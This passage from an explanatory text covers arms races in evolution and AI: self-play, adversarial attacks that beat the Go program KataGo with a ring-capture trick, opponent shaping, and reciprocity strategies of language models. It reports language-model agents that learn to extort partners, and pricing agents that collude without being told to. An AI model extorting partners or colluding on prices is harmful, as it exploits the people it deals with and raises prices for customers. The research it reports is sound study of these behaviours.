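| **Grow tall** | 6, 1 | 2, 2 |

Growing tall is better whatever the neighbour does, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. The two trees end up with 4 units between them instead of 10, although the same amount of light reaches the forest. Once all trees are tall, the same reasoning favours growing taller still. This escalation stops when the resources needed for another metre of trunk would outweigh the benefit of the light a tree would gain by overtopping its neighbours. As in the waiting contests between animals, the rivals lose much of the prize's value by competing for it. Each tree is well adapted to a forest of tall trees, but the forest would produce more seeds if they all stayed short.

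### When slower evolution pays

The side that evolves faster should usually have the advantage in an arms race. In a mutualism, a relationship between species that benefits both, each partner would gain more from a larger share of the benefits. Carl Bergstrom and Michael Lachmann showed in 2003 that the partner that evolves more slowly can get the larger share, which they called the Red King effect.

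Suppose partners from two species can each be generous or selfish. Two generous partners get 2 points each. When a selfish partner meets a generous one, the selfish partner gets 3 and the generous one gets 1. Two selfish partners get nothing. If a share g of the other species is generous, a generous individual averages 1 + g points and a selfish one averages 3g. A generous individual therefore does better than a selfish one when g is below one half, and worse when g is above it.

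If 40% of each species is generous at first, generous individuals do better than selfish ones in both, so generosity spreads. The faster-evolving species is the first to become more than half generous. From then on, selfish members of the slower species do better than generous ones. As selfishness spreads there, generosity becomes even more advantageous in the faster species. Eventually every member of the slower species gets 3 and every member of the faster one gets 1. The slower species ends up better off because its partner adapts first, much as a negotiator can gain by being unable to make concessions. The extortionate hosts in Hilbe and colleagues' simulations also benefited from adapting more slowly than their symbionts.

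The result depends on where the two species start. If 60% of each were generous, selfish individuals would do better in both, so the faster-evolving species would become selfish first and end up with the larger share. In *The shift between the Red Queen and the Red King effects*, Gao, Li and Wang (2015) found that rewards for cooperating, unequal payoffs and unequal numbers of partners can also change which species benefits.

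Corals may be an example of the Red King effect. They evolve more slowly than the algae that live inside them and supply them with food. *The extended phenotypes of marine symbioses* suggests that this difference in speed could repeatedly push the algae back towards generosity when more selfish types appear. But the model may need changes to fit corals, because each colony interacts with many algal cells at once. Testing it would also require data on the genetic diversity of both partners.

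## Self-play: arms races used to train AI

Rivals in an arms race may gain no advantage over each other, yet each becomes far better at the skills they compete on. AI developers use this effect in self-play, in which an agent trains against copies or earlier versions of itself. An agent learns little from an opponent it always beats or never beats. In self-play the opponent improves whenever the agent does, so the games stay close, and the developer needs no human teachers. Programs that learned this way matched or surpassed the best human players at backgammon, Go, chess and the video game Dota 2.

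*Co-Evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure* (Hillis, 1990) was an early demonstration that a moving target helps, and it used two populations instead of one. Hillis evolved sorting networks, which put a list of numbers in order through a fixed sequence of steps. Each step compares the numbers at two positions and swaps them if they are in the wrong order. The aim was to sort 16 numbers in as few steps as possible. The shortest known network, from 1969, needed 60. Hillis started with the 32 steps that most of the best networks shared and let evolution find the rest.

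At first he scored the networks on random test lists, and progress stalled. Almost every network soon passed most of the tests, so the scores barely separated good designs from better ones. A few decent designs also took over the population, and they could improve only by first getting worse. The best network evolved this way needed 65 steps.

Hillis then let the tests evolve too. Each "parasite" was a set of 10 to 20 test lists, scored by how many of them a neighbouring network failed to sort. Tests evolved to exploit flaws that many networks shared, so no flawed design could dominate for long. These runs produced a network with 61 steps. They also needed less computation per generation, because a few hard tests revealed more than many easy ones.

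### Progress, cycling and forgetting

Hillis could count the steps in a sorting network and check that it sorted correctly. Few games have a comparable measure of an agent's skill. An agent that plays an exact copy of itself wins as often as it loses throughout training, so its win rate doesn't show whether it has improved.

An agent's record against its previous version is also a poor measure of progress. Suppose an agent learns rock-paper-scissors by training only against its latest version. It starts with rock, switches to paper, then to scissors, and after three updates is playing rock again, even though each new version beat the one before it in every game.

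Training against all earlier versions slows the cycle. Paper is the best reply to a rock player, and it remains the best reply to one rock player and one paper player together, because it beats the first and ties with the second. Scissors becomes better only after paper has come up two or three times. Over many rounds, each move's share of the history approaches a third, which matches the game's equilibrium. But the newest version still plays a single move, so an opponent that knows the move can beat it every time. To avoid this, a player has to draw its moves at random from the whole history.

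A neural network that trains only on recent opponents may also lose the ability to beat older ones, much as a parasite population loses the types that infect hosts that have become rare.

Scores against current rivals can't show whether two coevolving populations are improving, cycling or drifting, because the opponents change along with the players. To measure progress, Dave Cliff and Geoffrey Miller proposed in 1995 playing the best individual of each generation against the best opponents of every earlier generation. Decaestecker's team later took a similar approach, testing water fleas against parasites from different years. A player that beats all the old opponents may still lose to one from outside its lineage that neither it nor its ancestors ever faced.

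OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents (2019) are a well-known case of apparent escalation. Two teams played in a simulated room with movable boxes and ramps, and they learned tactics that nobody had programmed. The hiders barricaded themselves behind boxes, and the seekers used a ramp to climb over. The hiders then locked the ramps in place, the seekers found a way to ride on top of a box, and the hiders began locking the boxes too.

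DeepMind's AlphaStar (2019) learned to play StarCraft II, where strategies can beat one another in a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. An agent that trains only against itself can therefore keep rediscovering old strategies. To avoid this, DeepMind trained a league of agents. The main agents played against current and past members, most often those that were hardest to beat. Other agents, called exploiters, trained to find weaknesses in the main agents or in the league as a whole, and didn't need to be good all-round players. AlphaStar was eventually rated above 99.8% of ranked human players.

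### Digital Red Queen

In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) ran an arms race in Core War, a programming game from 1984, with a language model writing the competitors. The competitors are small programs called warriors that share a circular memory of 8,000 cells. Each cell holds one instruction, and the machine runs one instruction from each warrior in turn. Nothing separates code from data, so a warrior can overwrite its rivals' instructions or its own. An instruction called DAT kills any process that executes it, so some warriors scatter DATs across the memory. Others copy themselves to many places or locate the enemy before attacking.

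In a battle with N warriors and T time steps, the survivors at each step share N/T points equally. If one of two warriors crashes halfway through, the survivor gets 1.5 points and the loser 0.5. If both last to the end, each gets 1.

The race starts with one warrior, w₀. In round t, the algorithm searches for

w_t = arg max_w E[Fitness(w; {w₀, …, w_{t−1}})],

which is the program with the highest expected score in a battle against all the earlier champions. The earlier champions stay as they are.

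Within a round, GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, writes altered copies of existing warriors. The algorithm sorts the warriors into a grid by how many parallel processes they start and how much memory they touch, then keeps only the best in each cell. A mediocre warrior with unusual behaviour can therefore survive, and altering it further can lead to better ones. When Kumar and colleagues put all the warriors in a single cell, the search did worse.

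They first ran single rounds, each against one of 294 human-written warriors. A warrior that the model wrote without any evolution beat 1.7% of the human warriors on average. After 1,000 evolutionary steps against each opponent, 96.3% of the human warriors lost to or tied with at least one of the resulting specialists. But a single specialist beat or tied only 27.9% of them on average, because it had learned mainly to beat its own opponent.

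Kumar and colleagues then ran the race for many rounds, starting from 96 human-written programs, and tested the champions against 317 human-written warriors. On average, champions beat or tied more of them in later rounds. One evolved warrior beat 80% of them and tied 4%. After the starting program, each run trained only against its own earlier champions, so these results are evidence that the warriors also improved against opponents outside their lineage.

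The champions of separate runs also came to behave more alike. Kumar and colleagues measured a warrior's behaviour by its scores against the human programs, and these scores varied less from run to run in later rounds. They found no similar convergence in the code, which they compared using numerical summaries produced by another language model. They liken this to convergent evolution, such as the independent evolution of eyes in mammals and insects.

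The trend behind this appealing comparison is weak and appears only when the runs are taken together. Some of it may be arithmetic, since if two warriors each beat 80% of the same opponents, at least 60% of those opponents must lose to both. All the runs also used the same model and instructions. Within a run, behaviour changed more slowly in later rounds partly because of the update rule, under which the newest champion makes up half of the opposition in round 2 but only a tenth in round 10.

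Training against more predecessors made cycling much rarer. Kumar and colleagues counted sets of three warriors in which a beats b, b beats c and c beats a. They found 77% fewer of these sets when each new warrior trained against up to ten predecessors than when it trained against only the last one. Some cycles would be expected to remain, and did, because a warrior can score well in a battle with all its predecessors at once without being able to beat each of them in a duel.

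Digital Red Queen is a simplified arms race, because each champion stops adapting when its round ends. In nature, hosts and parasites keep adapting at the same time. Sakana AI's summary of its own project, *Digital Red Queen*, leaves this to future work. All the main results come from one small model, though larger ones brought no significant improvement in early trials. Cooperation also can't raise the warriors' combined score, because as long as any survive, the total is the same whether they fight or leave each other alone. The experiment therefore can't show whether such programs would settle on a truce.

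### Go programs with a blind spot

Human-written warriors are a useful outside test, but nobody wrote them to defeat these particular champions. An opponent that searches for an agent's weaknesses is a harder test, and self-play agents can fail it badly.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, successfully attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which had learned by self-play. There were good reasons to expect the attack to fail. Idealised versions of self-play provably converge to a Nash equilibrium, which no opponent can exploit in a two-player zero-sum game, and other researchers had argued that rock-paper-scissors relationships fade in games like Go as players get stronger.

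Wang and colleagues trained a program to beat a fixed copy of the Go program KataGo. The attacker could query KataGo's network to predict its replies, but during a game it could only place stones or pass, like any other player. The first attacker got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. This worked only when KataGo did little or no look-ahead.

After blocking that trick with a fixed rule, Wang and colleagues trained another attacker. This one lured KataGo into forming a large ring-shaped group of stones and then captured the group. It won more than 97% of games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, and 72% when KataGo searched ten million positions per move. Training it took less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. Human experts have since learned this second trick and used it to beat several top Go programs.

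However, the attacker can lose to amateurs, who lose to professionals, who lose to KataGo, which loses to the attacker, so the cycle persists far above human level. The rare-enemy principle probably explains KataGo's weakness. KataGo trained against copies of itself, which shared its blind spot and would not set this trap, so misjudging ring-shaped groups rarely lost it a game.

KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of the self-play games from positions based on the attack. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this repair and two others. They alternated between training an attacker and training a defender for nine rounds, and they separately built a new Go program on a vision transformer, in case the weakness came from KataGo's kind of neural network. They then trained new attackers against each defended program. The table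 gives the attackers' win rates when the defender searched 65,536 positions per move.

| Repair | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|
| Positions based on known attacks | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 78% |

All three attackers used variants of the ring trick. The variants look much the same to human players, who can stop them all equally easily, but a program that had learned to stop one often lost to the next. Tseng and colleagues also found an unrelated attack, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason and the attacker uses the exchange to revive a dead group. This attack won 91% of games against a repaired KataGo using a smaller search.

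The nine-round race passes Cliff and Miller's test. Later defenders generally beat all earlier attackers, and later attackers beat all earlier defenders, so the race escalated rather than cycled. But the final defender was vulnerable to new attacks. An attacker that took no part in the race won 81% of games against it after using less than 5% as much computation as the defender. This attacker almost always lost when the defender searched eight times as many positions, so the training gave some protection.

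The defender needed little computation to learn to stop any one attack. Finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them, which limited how many the defender could train on. Tseng and colleagues suggest faster ways to generate varied attacks and training methods that maintain a population of strategies, as AlphaStar's league did. They also suggest defences that keep updating while an attacker is learning. A program that no longer updates is like a host that has stopped evolving while its parasite continues to evolve.

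KataGo has since moved to transformers, and AI Sensei's *Transformers are here better analysis for everyone* reports that the new network misreads complicated fights less often. But greater strength and a new architecture didn't protect earlier programs, so they aren't good reasons to assume the weakness is gone.

Self-play agents can be brittle in games other than Go. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) describes agents for simplified poker and other small games that do badly when an adversary strategically chooses actions to remove from their options. Further training did not restore their performance. Unlike the Go attackers, this adversary could change what its victim was allowed to do.

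### Self-play for language models

Developers of language models have also taken up self-play, to improve a model's reasoning in general. In *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025), a single model played both sides of three simple games: tic-tac-toe, a three-card form of poker and a negotiation over resources. The only reward was the result of the game. This training raised the average score of a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, from 34.0% to 44.5% on eight tests of mathematics and other reasoning. Training it instead to imitate 25,000 games played by a larger model raised the score only to 39.7%. Training against fixed opponents also worked less well than self-play, because the model learned to exploit their habits.

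When one model plays both sides, it has to learn from two opposite rewards for the same game. Liu and colleagues therefore kept a running average of the results for each side of each game, and subtracted it from each new result to get the reward. If a win scores 1 and a loss −1, a first player that wins 70% of its games and loses the rest averages 0.4. Its reward is then 0.6 for a win and −1.4 for a loss. Without this correction, the model stopped writing out its reasoning after about 200 training steps, and the benefit for other tasks disappeared.

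Three games offer little variety, so in *GameSmith*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had language models write new ones. Fixed code handled the rewards and the hidden information. A second model programmed each game again from its written rules, and the researchers rejected the game if the two versions ever gave different results. This produced 26 new games and hundreds of variants. On a broader set of 13 tests, Qwen3-4B-Base rose from 45.5% to 62.5% after imitating a larger model's self-play on these games, and to 64.9% after self-play of its own.

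Most of that gain came from the larger model's teaching. When the same teacher supplied an equal amount of reasoning data without games, the small model reached 60.8%. The games added 1.7 points, and the small model's own self-play added another 2.4.

Both projects treat every game as zero-sum, even the negotiations. Two traders who value goods differently can both gain from an exchange, but here a gain counts only if it is larger than the other player's. A deal that benefits both equally is a draw and earns no reward. The agents therefore learn to measure their success against the other player's, which is the envy that Axelrod warned against.

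### Unfamiliar partners

Rewarding agents for their joint success removes their incentive to beat each other, but it doesn't ensure that they can cooperate with partners they didn't train with. In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy guarantees a minimum payoff whatever the opponent does. That guarantee doesn't hold in cooperative games, which often have many equilibria. A strategy from one equilibrium can fail completely with a partner who follows another.

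*Other-Play* (Hu et al., 2020) illustrates this with a game of ten levers. Two players each pull one without communicating, and they get a reward only if they pull the same one. Nine of the levers give a reward of 1, and the tenth gives 0.9. In self-play, an agent settles on one of the nine and gets 1 every time. Two agents trained separately usually settle on different levers. They match one time in nine, for an average reward of 0.11. Both would have done better with the tenth lever, which gives a smaller reward but is the only one that stands out.

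The same thing happens in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and can give only a few hints. Self-play agents invent private codes, such as using a hint about one colour to mean "discard your oldest card". In experiments by Hu and colleagues, a strong agent averaged about 24 points out of 25 with its own training partner, but fewer than 3 with agents that had trained separately by the same method. They then shuffled the colours differently for each player during training, so that codes tied to particular colours stopped working. Separately trained agents then averaged about 15 points together.

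In 2019, Micah Carroll and colleagues studied a game based on *Overcooked*, in which two cooks share a cramped kitchen and must deliver soup without blocking each other. Self-play agents worked very well with copies of themselves but much less well with people, who didn't move as a copy would. Agents that trained with a model of human play did better with people. A Go program can exploit an opponent's departure from perfect play, but a cook has to adapt when a partner goes the wrong way around the kitchen, because both lose if they collide.

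Diplomacy combines this problem with conflicting interests. Seven players compete for territory on a map of Europe, and hardly anyone can advance without allies. In 2021, researchers at Meta trained an agent entirely by self-play. It was superhuman in a two-player version, but in the full version it did poorly among agents that had learned from human games. The researchers concluded that self-play alone may not be enough. Meta's later agent Cicero, which Liu and colleagues describe as a language model joined to a separate planning algorithm, played at a strong human level. Its planner favoured moves that people would plausibly make, so it could form alliances with people who had never played with it.

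## Reinforcement learners in social dilemmas

The simplest way to train agents for a social dilemma is to let each one maximise its own reward and treat the others as part of its environment. Researchers call these agents independent or naive learners. They tend to learn to defect, even when the same two agents meet repeatedly and both would earn more by reciprocating.

### Why independent learners defect

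Many learning agents follow a gradient. They estimate how their expected reward would change if they altered each of their parameters slightly, then move the parameters in the direction that raises it. Suppose an agent in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma cooperates with probability x and its partner with probability y. With the usual payoffs, the agent's expected reward is

V = 1 − x + 4y − xy.

Raising x changes V at a rate of −(1 + y), which is negative whatever the partner does, so every update makes the agent less cooperative. The partner's updates lower y in the same way. Raising y would change V at a rate of 4 − x, which is at least 3. The agent has more to gain from a change in its partner's behaviour than from a change in its own, but an independent learner treats y as fixed.

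In a repeated game, cooperation can also affect what the partner does next. Let r be the difference between the partner's chance of cooperating after the agent cooperates and its chance after the agent defects. Tit for tat has an r of 1, and a partner that ignores the agent's moves has an r of 0. If the partner responds only to the last move, and the agent's own next move doesn't depend on this one, cooperating now loses 1 + y in this round and gains wr(4 − x) in the next. Cooperation therefore pays if

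wr(4 − x) > 1 + y.

When x, y and r are all 1, the condition becomes w > 2/3, the threshold at which tit for tat resists invasion. But an untrained partner behaves more or less at random, so its r is close to 0. With w = 0.9 and both agents cooperating half the time, cooperation has the higher expected payoff only if r exceeds 0.48. Both agents therefore start learning to defect.

Independent learners have little reason to become more responsive during training. Retaliation is useful mainly because it leads the partner to learn to cooperate, and an independent learner's gradient does not account for the partner's learning.

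In *Multiagent reinforcement learning in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Sandholm and Crites (1996) used Q-learning, in which an agent estimates the long-run reward for each action in each situation and usually picks the action with the highest estimate. All their agents learned to play optimally against tit for tat, a fixed strategy, but they had trouble against other learners, whose behaviour kept changing. Agents that saw a longer history and explored for longer did best. Later papers cite this work as the first demonstration that two Q-learners end up defecting, although its abstract reports only that agents had difficulty playing against other learners.

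In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) gave naive learners the exact gradient, which ruled out poor gradient estimates as the cause of mutual defection. In their version of the iterated prisoner's dilemma, each player got −1 per round for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection. Over 50 training runs, the naive learners averaged −1.98 per round.

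### Scarcity and aggression

A player in the prisoner's dilemma only has to choose a move, but in most real dilemmas an agent also has to learn how to carry out its choice. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) studied this by training independent Q-learners with neural networks on two simple video games.

In Gathering, two players collect apples that grow back after a delay. Either can fire a beam, and a player hit twice disappears for a set time. Hitting a rival earns no direct reward. After 40 million steps of training, agents fired little where apples were plentiful and more often where they grew back slowly. They were also more aggressive when a hit removed the rival for longer. In the Hawk-Dove game, Hawks become rarer as fights become more harmful, but in Gathering a longer absence also gives the attacker more time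 alone with the apples.

Leibo and colleagues then matched peaceful agents against aggressive ones and recorded their rewards. Most of the dilemmas they found in Gathering had the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma. Some versions of their second game, Wolfpack, did too. In Wolfpack, two wolves earn more if both are near the prey when one catches it.

Larger neural networks nevertheless had opposite effects in the two games, making agents more aggressive in Gathering but more cooperative in Wolfpack. Aiming a beam at a moving rival is harder to learn than picking apples, and hunting together is harder to learn than hunting alone. A more capable learner is better at whichever behaviour is harder, so greater capability can make agents either more or less cooperative.

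Agents that gave more weight to future rewards defected more in both games. In Axelrod's theory, a longer future makes cooperation easier to sustain, but only among players that reciprocate. For an independent learner in Gathering, a longer future mainly increases the benefit of removing a rival now and collecting apples undisturbed later.

### Shaping a partner's learning

An agent can do better if it accounts for how its behaviour changes what its partner learns. Researchers call this opponent shaping, although the "opponent" may be a potential ally. Foerster and colleagues introduced it with a method called LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness).

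A naive learner with parameters θ₁ tries to raise its expected reward V₁(θ₁, θ₂), where θ₂ stands for its partner's current parameters. A LOLA agent instead tries to raise V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), its reward after the partner's next learning step. It assumes that the partner is a naive learner, so Δθ₂ = η∇₂V₂, where η is the size of the partner's step and ∇₂ is the gradient with respect to θ₂. With a step size of δ for the agent itself, the update is approximately

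θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ∇₁V₁ + δη(∇₂V₁)ᵀ∇₁∇₂V₂.

The first added term is the naive update. The second multiplies how much the agent would gain from a change in its partner (∇₂V₁) by how much the agent can affect the direction of its partner's learning (∇₁∇₂V₂).

In the one-shot dilemma, the partner's slope is −(1 + x), so the partner has even more reason to defect if the agent becomes more cooperative. The extra term is −δη(4 − x), which pushes the agent further towards defection.

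In the repeated game, the agent can also adjust its own responsiveness, which r now denotes. The partner gains wr(4 − y) in the next round by cooperating. A higher r gives the partner more reason to cooperate, so the extra term pushes r up, towards tit for tat.

With exact gradients, pairs of LOLA agents averaged a payoff of −1.06 per round and played tit for tat with a probability of 81%, compared with 21% for naive pairs. When the LOLA agents had to estimate the gradients from sampled games, their average payoff fell to −1.17 and the probability to 66%. The table gives the average payoff per round to the agent on the left in a separate set of runs that compared the learning rules directly.

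| | Against a naive learner | Against a LOLA agent |
|---|---|---|
| **Naive learner** | −1.99 | −1.54 |
| **LOLA agent** | −1.28 | −1.04 |

An agent earns a higher reward by switching to LOLA whatever learning method the other agent uses, and both do best if both switch. Foerster and colleagues also tried an agent that assumed its partner was using LOLA. It earned less against a LOLA agent than another LOLA agent did, so they found no sign of an arms race in which agents anticipate each other's learning ever more deeply.

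A LOLA agent needs its partner's parameters, or has to estimate them from the partner's moves. In a game where two agents collect coloured coins and an agent harms its partner by taking the partner's colour, LOLA agents took their own colour about 80% of the time, but only about 60% when they had to estimate each other's parameters. LOLA's computation also grows with the square of the number of parameters, which rules out language models.

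LOLA's assumption that its partner is naive is also false whenever two LOLA agents meet. *COLA* (2022) calls their behaviour "arrogant", because each expects to shape the other without being shaped itself, and notes that LOLA can push agents away from stable outcomes. *LOQA* (2024) reviews several fixes, including one that drops the false assumption and another that blends LOLA with a more stable method.

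A more basic problem is that a shaping agent influences its partner's learning to increase its own reward. In the table, a LOLA agent earns more than its naive partner. Both still earn more than two naive learners do when paired together, but the method doesn't guarantee this.

### Advantage Alignment

Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, found a simpler way to shape a partner. An action's *advantage* is how much more reward it brings than the agent could expect on average in that situation. Ordinary reinforcement learning makes an action more likely in proportion to its advantage to the agent, A₁. Advantage Alignment uses

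A₁ + βwSA₂,

where A₂ is the advantage to the partner, β sets the strength of the effect, and S is the sum of the agent's own earlier advantages, with older ones counting for less.

Suppose cooperating has an advantage of −1 for the agent and 3 for its partner, and βw is 0.5. If the agent has recently done well, with S = 1, the total is −1 + 1.5 = 0.5, and cooperation becomes more likely. If it has done badly, with S = −1, the total is −2.5, and cooperation becomes less likely. The agent therefore learns to help only partners that have been good for it. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, agents trained this way played close to tit for tat. Duque and colleagues also proved that, under certain assumptions, LOLA's extra term contains a similar product of the two agents' advantages.

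In a larger test, seven agents harvested apples that stop growing back if none are left nearby. Five were copies of the trained agent, and two were exploiters. On a scale where random play scores 0 and an agent trained as an exploiter scores 1, the best Advantage Alignment agent averaged 1.63, and no other method exceeded 0.94.

Training every agent to maximize the group's total reward produces agents that others can exploit. In a negotiation game, agents trained this way did well with each other but kept cooperating with greedy agents, because they had never learned to retaliate.

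### Shaping among language models

Ordinary reinforcement learning can lead language models to defect, even though they have been trained on a great deal of text about fairness and reciprocity. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) used it to train several models on three dilemmas, including the iterated prisoner's dilemma, with the moves renamed A and B so that the models would not simply recall the famous game. The models initially tended to cooperate, but in all three games their rewards settled at the level of greedy play. The resulting greedy agents could also exploit GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger OpenAI model that the researchers ran with little reasoning.

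Training with Advantage Alignment instead produced models that cooperated with each other and punished greedy players. A naive learner trained against a fixed copy of one of these models learned to cooperate with it rather than exploit it. However, the training requires access to the other agent's rewards. A developer can provide this access between copies of its own model, but rival companies may be less willing to share their agents' rewards.

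Language models can also use shaping to exploit each other. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025), a shaper played five 20-round matches against a naive learner. The naive learner updated after every match, while the shaper updated only after all five, so the shaper could learn how its play affected its partner's later behaviour. The shaper earned 3.96 per round and its partner 0.10, whereas two naive learners playing each other earned 1 each.

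This is worse for the partner than extortion, which leaves a cooperative partner with more than the payoff for mutual defection. Here the partner could have earned at least 1 by always defecting, but it had learned not to. The shaper's rate of cooperation fell sharply, then held steady at a level that kept the partner cooperating, and finally declined slowly. As in the Red King effect, the party that adapted more slowly got the larger share.

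The same method can benefit both agents. When Garcia Segura and colleagues raised the shaper's reward for mutual cooperation, every run ended with both agents cooperating, and the naive learner earned 2.86. All these results come from one small model, Gemma 2 2B, that could only choose between fixed moves. Agents that can talk may be easier or harder to shape.

### Cooperation by working out who the partner is

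These shapers are designed to learn more slowly than their partners. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) removed LOLA's need for second derivatives by letting agents observe long histories that contain traces of their partners' learning. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) obtained cooperation from ordinary reinforcement learning, without special roles for fast and slow learners.

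They changed the training partners so that each agent played half its matches against another learner and half against simple programs with randomly chosen responses to the previous round. Nothing identified the partner, so the agent had to work out from the partner's moves how best to respond. The agents learned to cooperate with each other.

Weis and colleagues traced this result through separate experiments:

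- An agent trained only against the random programs learned to identify its partner's strategy during a match and adapt to it.
- A new agent trained against a frozen copy of that adaptive agent learned to extort it.
- Two extortioners trained against each other pushed each other into cooperating, at first within a match and then permanently, as their parameters changed.

An agent that adapts during a match is in effect a fast learner, so a partner can shape its behavior. Its parameters also change slowly between matches, so it can learn to shape others. When two such agents try to extort each other, each makes cooperation the other's best response.

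Removing the random programs led to mutual defection, and so did telling the agents whom they faced. An agent that knows its partner from the start doesn't need to adapt during the match, so its partner has no adaptation to shape. Reliable identification therefore kept these agents from learning to cooperate, but trained agents still need to tell partners apart in order to reciprocate.

Weis and colleagues expect the approach to scale to language models, because these models train on varied data and adapt to what they read. But they tested only small networks in two-player games. Their matches also always lasted 100 rounds, and a network with more capacity might learn to count the rounds and defect at the end.

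### Pricing algorithms

Cooperation between two agents can harm everyone else. Sellers who all keep their prices high are cooperating in a social dilemma, and their customers pay more. Each seller could gain by undercutting the others, but all of them would earn less in a price war.

Suppose n identical sellers share a total profit M in each period at the high price. One that undercuts the rest takes almost all of M once, and the price war that follows leaves nobody any profit. Keeping the price high is at least as good if

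M/(n(1 − w)) ≥ M, or w ≥ 1 − 1/n.

The threshold is 0.5 for two sellers and 0.9 for ten. If software can respond to a price cut within minutes, the seller who made the cut has little time to profit from it, so w in this model is close to 1.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) had Q-learning programs repeatedly set prices in a simulated market. The programs consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price, without communicating. To find out what kept prices high, the researchers forced one program to cut its price. Its rival cut its price too, and both then gradually returned to high prices, a pattern of reciprocity with forgiveness. High prices also persisted when the number of sellers changed or their costs differed.

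The test matters because high prices alone don't prove that programs are reciprocating. Some simulated learners also end up charging too much, even though they have no memory of past prices and so can't retaliate.

*Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bertrand, Duque and colleagues, 2023) proved that Q-learners can learn to cooperate under some conditions, even though independent learners should undercut each other by the gradient argument above. The two players share one table of estimates and remember only the last round. At first they always defect, but they overestimate what cooperation would earn. Their estimate for defection then falls towards its true value until cooperation looks better. Because they share a table, both switch at once, so neither ends up cooperating with a defector. They eventually learn win-stay lose-shift.

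This requires w > (T − R)/(R − P), which is impossible with the usual payoffs because the right-hand side is 1, so the temptation to defect has to be smaller. Competing sellers don't normally share a table either, though sellers that use the same pricing software may come closer to it.

Some evidence from real markets comes from German petrol stations, where machine-learning tools for setting prices spread after 2017. Bertrand and colleagues cite a finding by Assad and others that adoption raised profit margins only where multiple competitors used the tools. One would expect this if the programs had learned to reciprocate, since a program can't keep prices high against a rival that keeps undercutting it.

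Q-learners often need long training to collude, and competitors may be able to exploit them (*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, 2026). Language models need no such training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) found that pricing agents based on language models quickly reached prices and profits above the competitive level without being told to collude. The agents set these prices partly to avoid a price war. The August 2026 version of the paper extends the result to auctions.

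Researchers disagree about how durable such collusion would be outside the laboratory. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) cites a reply called *On the fragility of AI agent collusion*, but also a position paper calling for AI agents to be certified before they make market decisions. One reason to expect fragility is that collusion in the simple model above requires every seller to be patient enough. A single seller with a w of 0.4, perhaps because it is close to bankruptcy, would undercut even the most patient rival. Experiments in which every seller runs similar software may therefore overstate the danger in a mixed market, as the German evidence also suggests.

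Fish and colleagues found that seemingly harmless phrases in an agent's instructions substantially changed how far prices rose. A seller that rewords its agent's instructions could therefore start or end collusion by accident, and a regulator who read the instructions might find nothing wrong with them.

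## Language-model agents in repeated dilemmas

Agents that learn by trial and error may need millions of rounds to settle on a strategy, but a language model can play immediately. It reads the rules and the moves so far, then picks its next move using what it learned in training. An assistant that shares an API with hundreds of others would also rely on its earlier training, so its users would depend on habits that its developers may not have trained for that situation.

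### Answering a defection

One way to test whether a model reciprocates is to ask for its move after each possible outcome. Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026) did this 50 times per outcome in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*. They called the moves L and R and said only that the interaction would last several rounds. After mutual cooperation, all five models cooperated every time. The table shows how often the models cooperated in three other situations.

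| | First round | After only the partner defected | After only the model defected |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Sonnet 4** | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| **Gemini 2.5 Pro** | 82% | 0% | 2% |
| **GPT-4o** | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| **GPT-5** | 100% | 0% | 54% |
| **Llama 3.3 70B** | 100% | 26% | 98% |

All five models reciprocated, and four of them always defected right after a partner exploited them. They differed more in what they did after exploiting a partner themselves. Claude always went back to cooperating. GPT-4o cooperated only after mutual cooperation, so one defection by either side ended cooperation for good, as it did with the strategy Friedman in Axelrod's first tournament.

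Claude also cooperated after every round of mutual defection, so constant defectors do about as well against its strategy as cooperators do. Win-stay lose-shift has the same weakness. It did little harm when Pal and colleagues played the five models' strategies against each other, and Claude's came first under 12 of the 15 sets of conditions.

Language models have also done well in a much larger tournament. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models through the Lens of Game Theory*, from Microsoft, entered them against 240 classical strategies, and they matched and sometimes beat the best. The models were nice, provocable and generous, and they adjusted within a few rounds when an opponent changed strategy mid-match.

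GPT-4, an earlier model, looked much less forgiving. In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) had it play ten-round games of known length. Each player got 8 points if both cooperated and 5 if both defected. If only one defected, it got 10 and its partner got nothing. When one opponent defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine, GPT-4 cooperated in the first round and defected in the rest. It mostly did the same when the researchers changed the labels, the currency or the cover story.

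GPT-4 earned 90 points by refusing to forgive this opponent, which cooperated whatever GPT-4 did. It would have earned 72 if it had gone back to cooperating. With a partner that always cooperated, GPT-4 cooperated in all ten rounds and earned 80 points, although constant defection would have earned 100. A player interested only in points would have exploited both partners, but GPT-4 exploited only the one that had defected first. It started cooperating again when Akata and colleagues mentioned that the other player sometimes makes mistakes.

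### When the future is short

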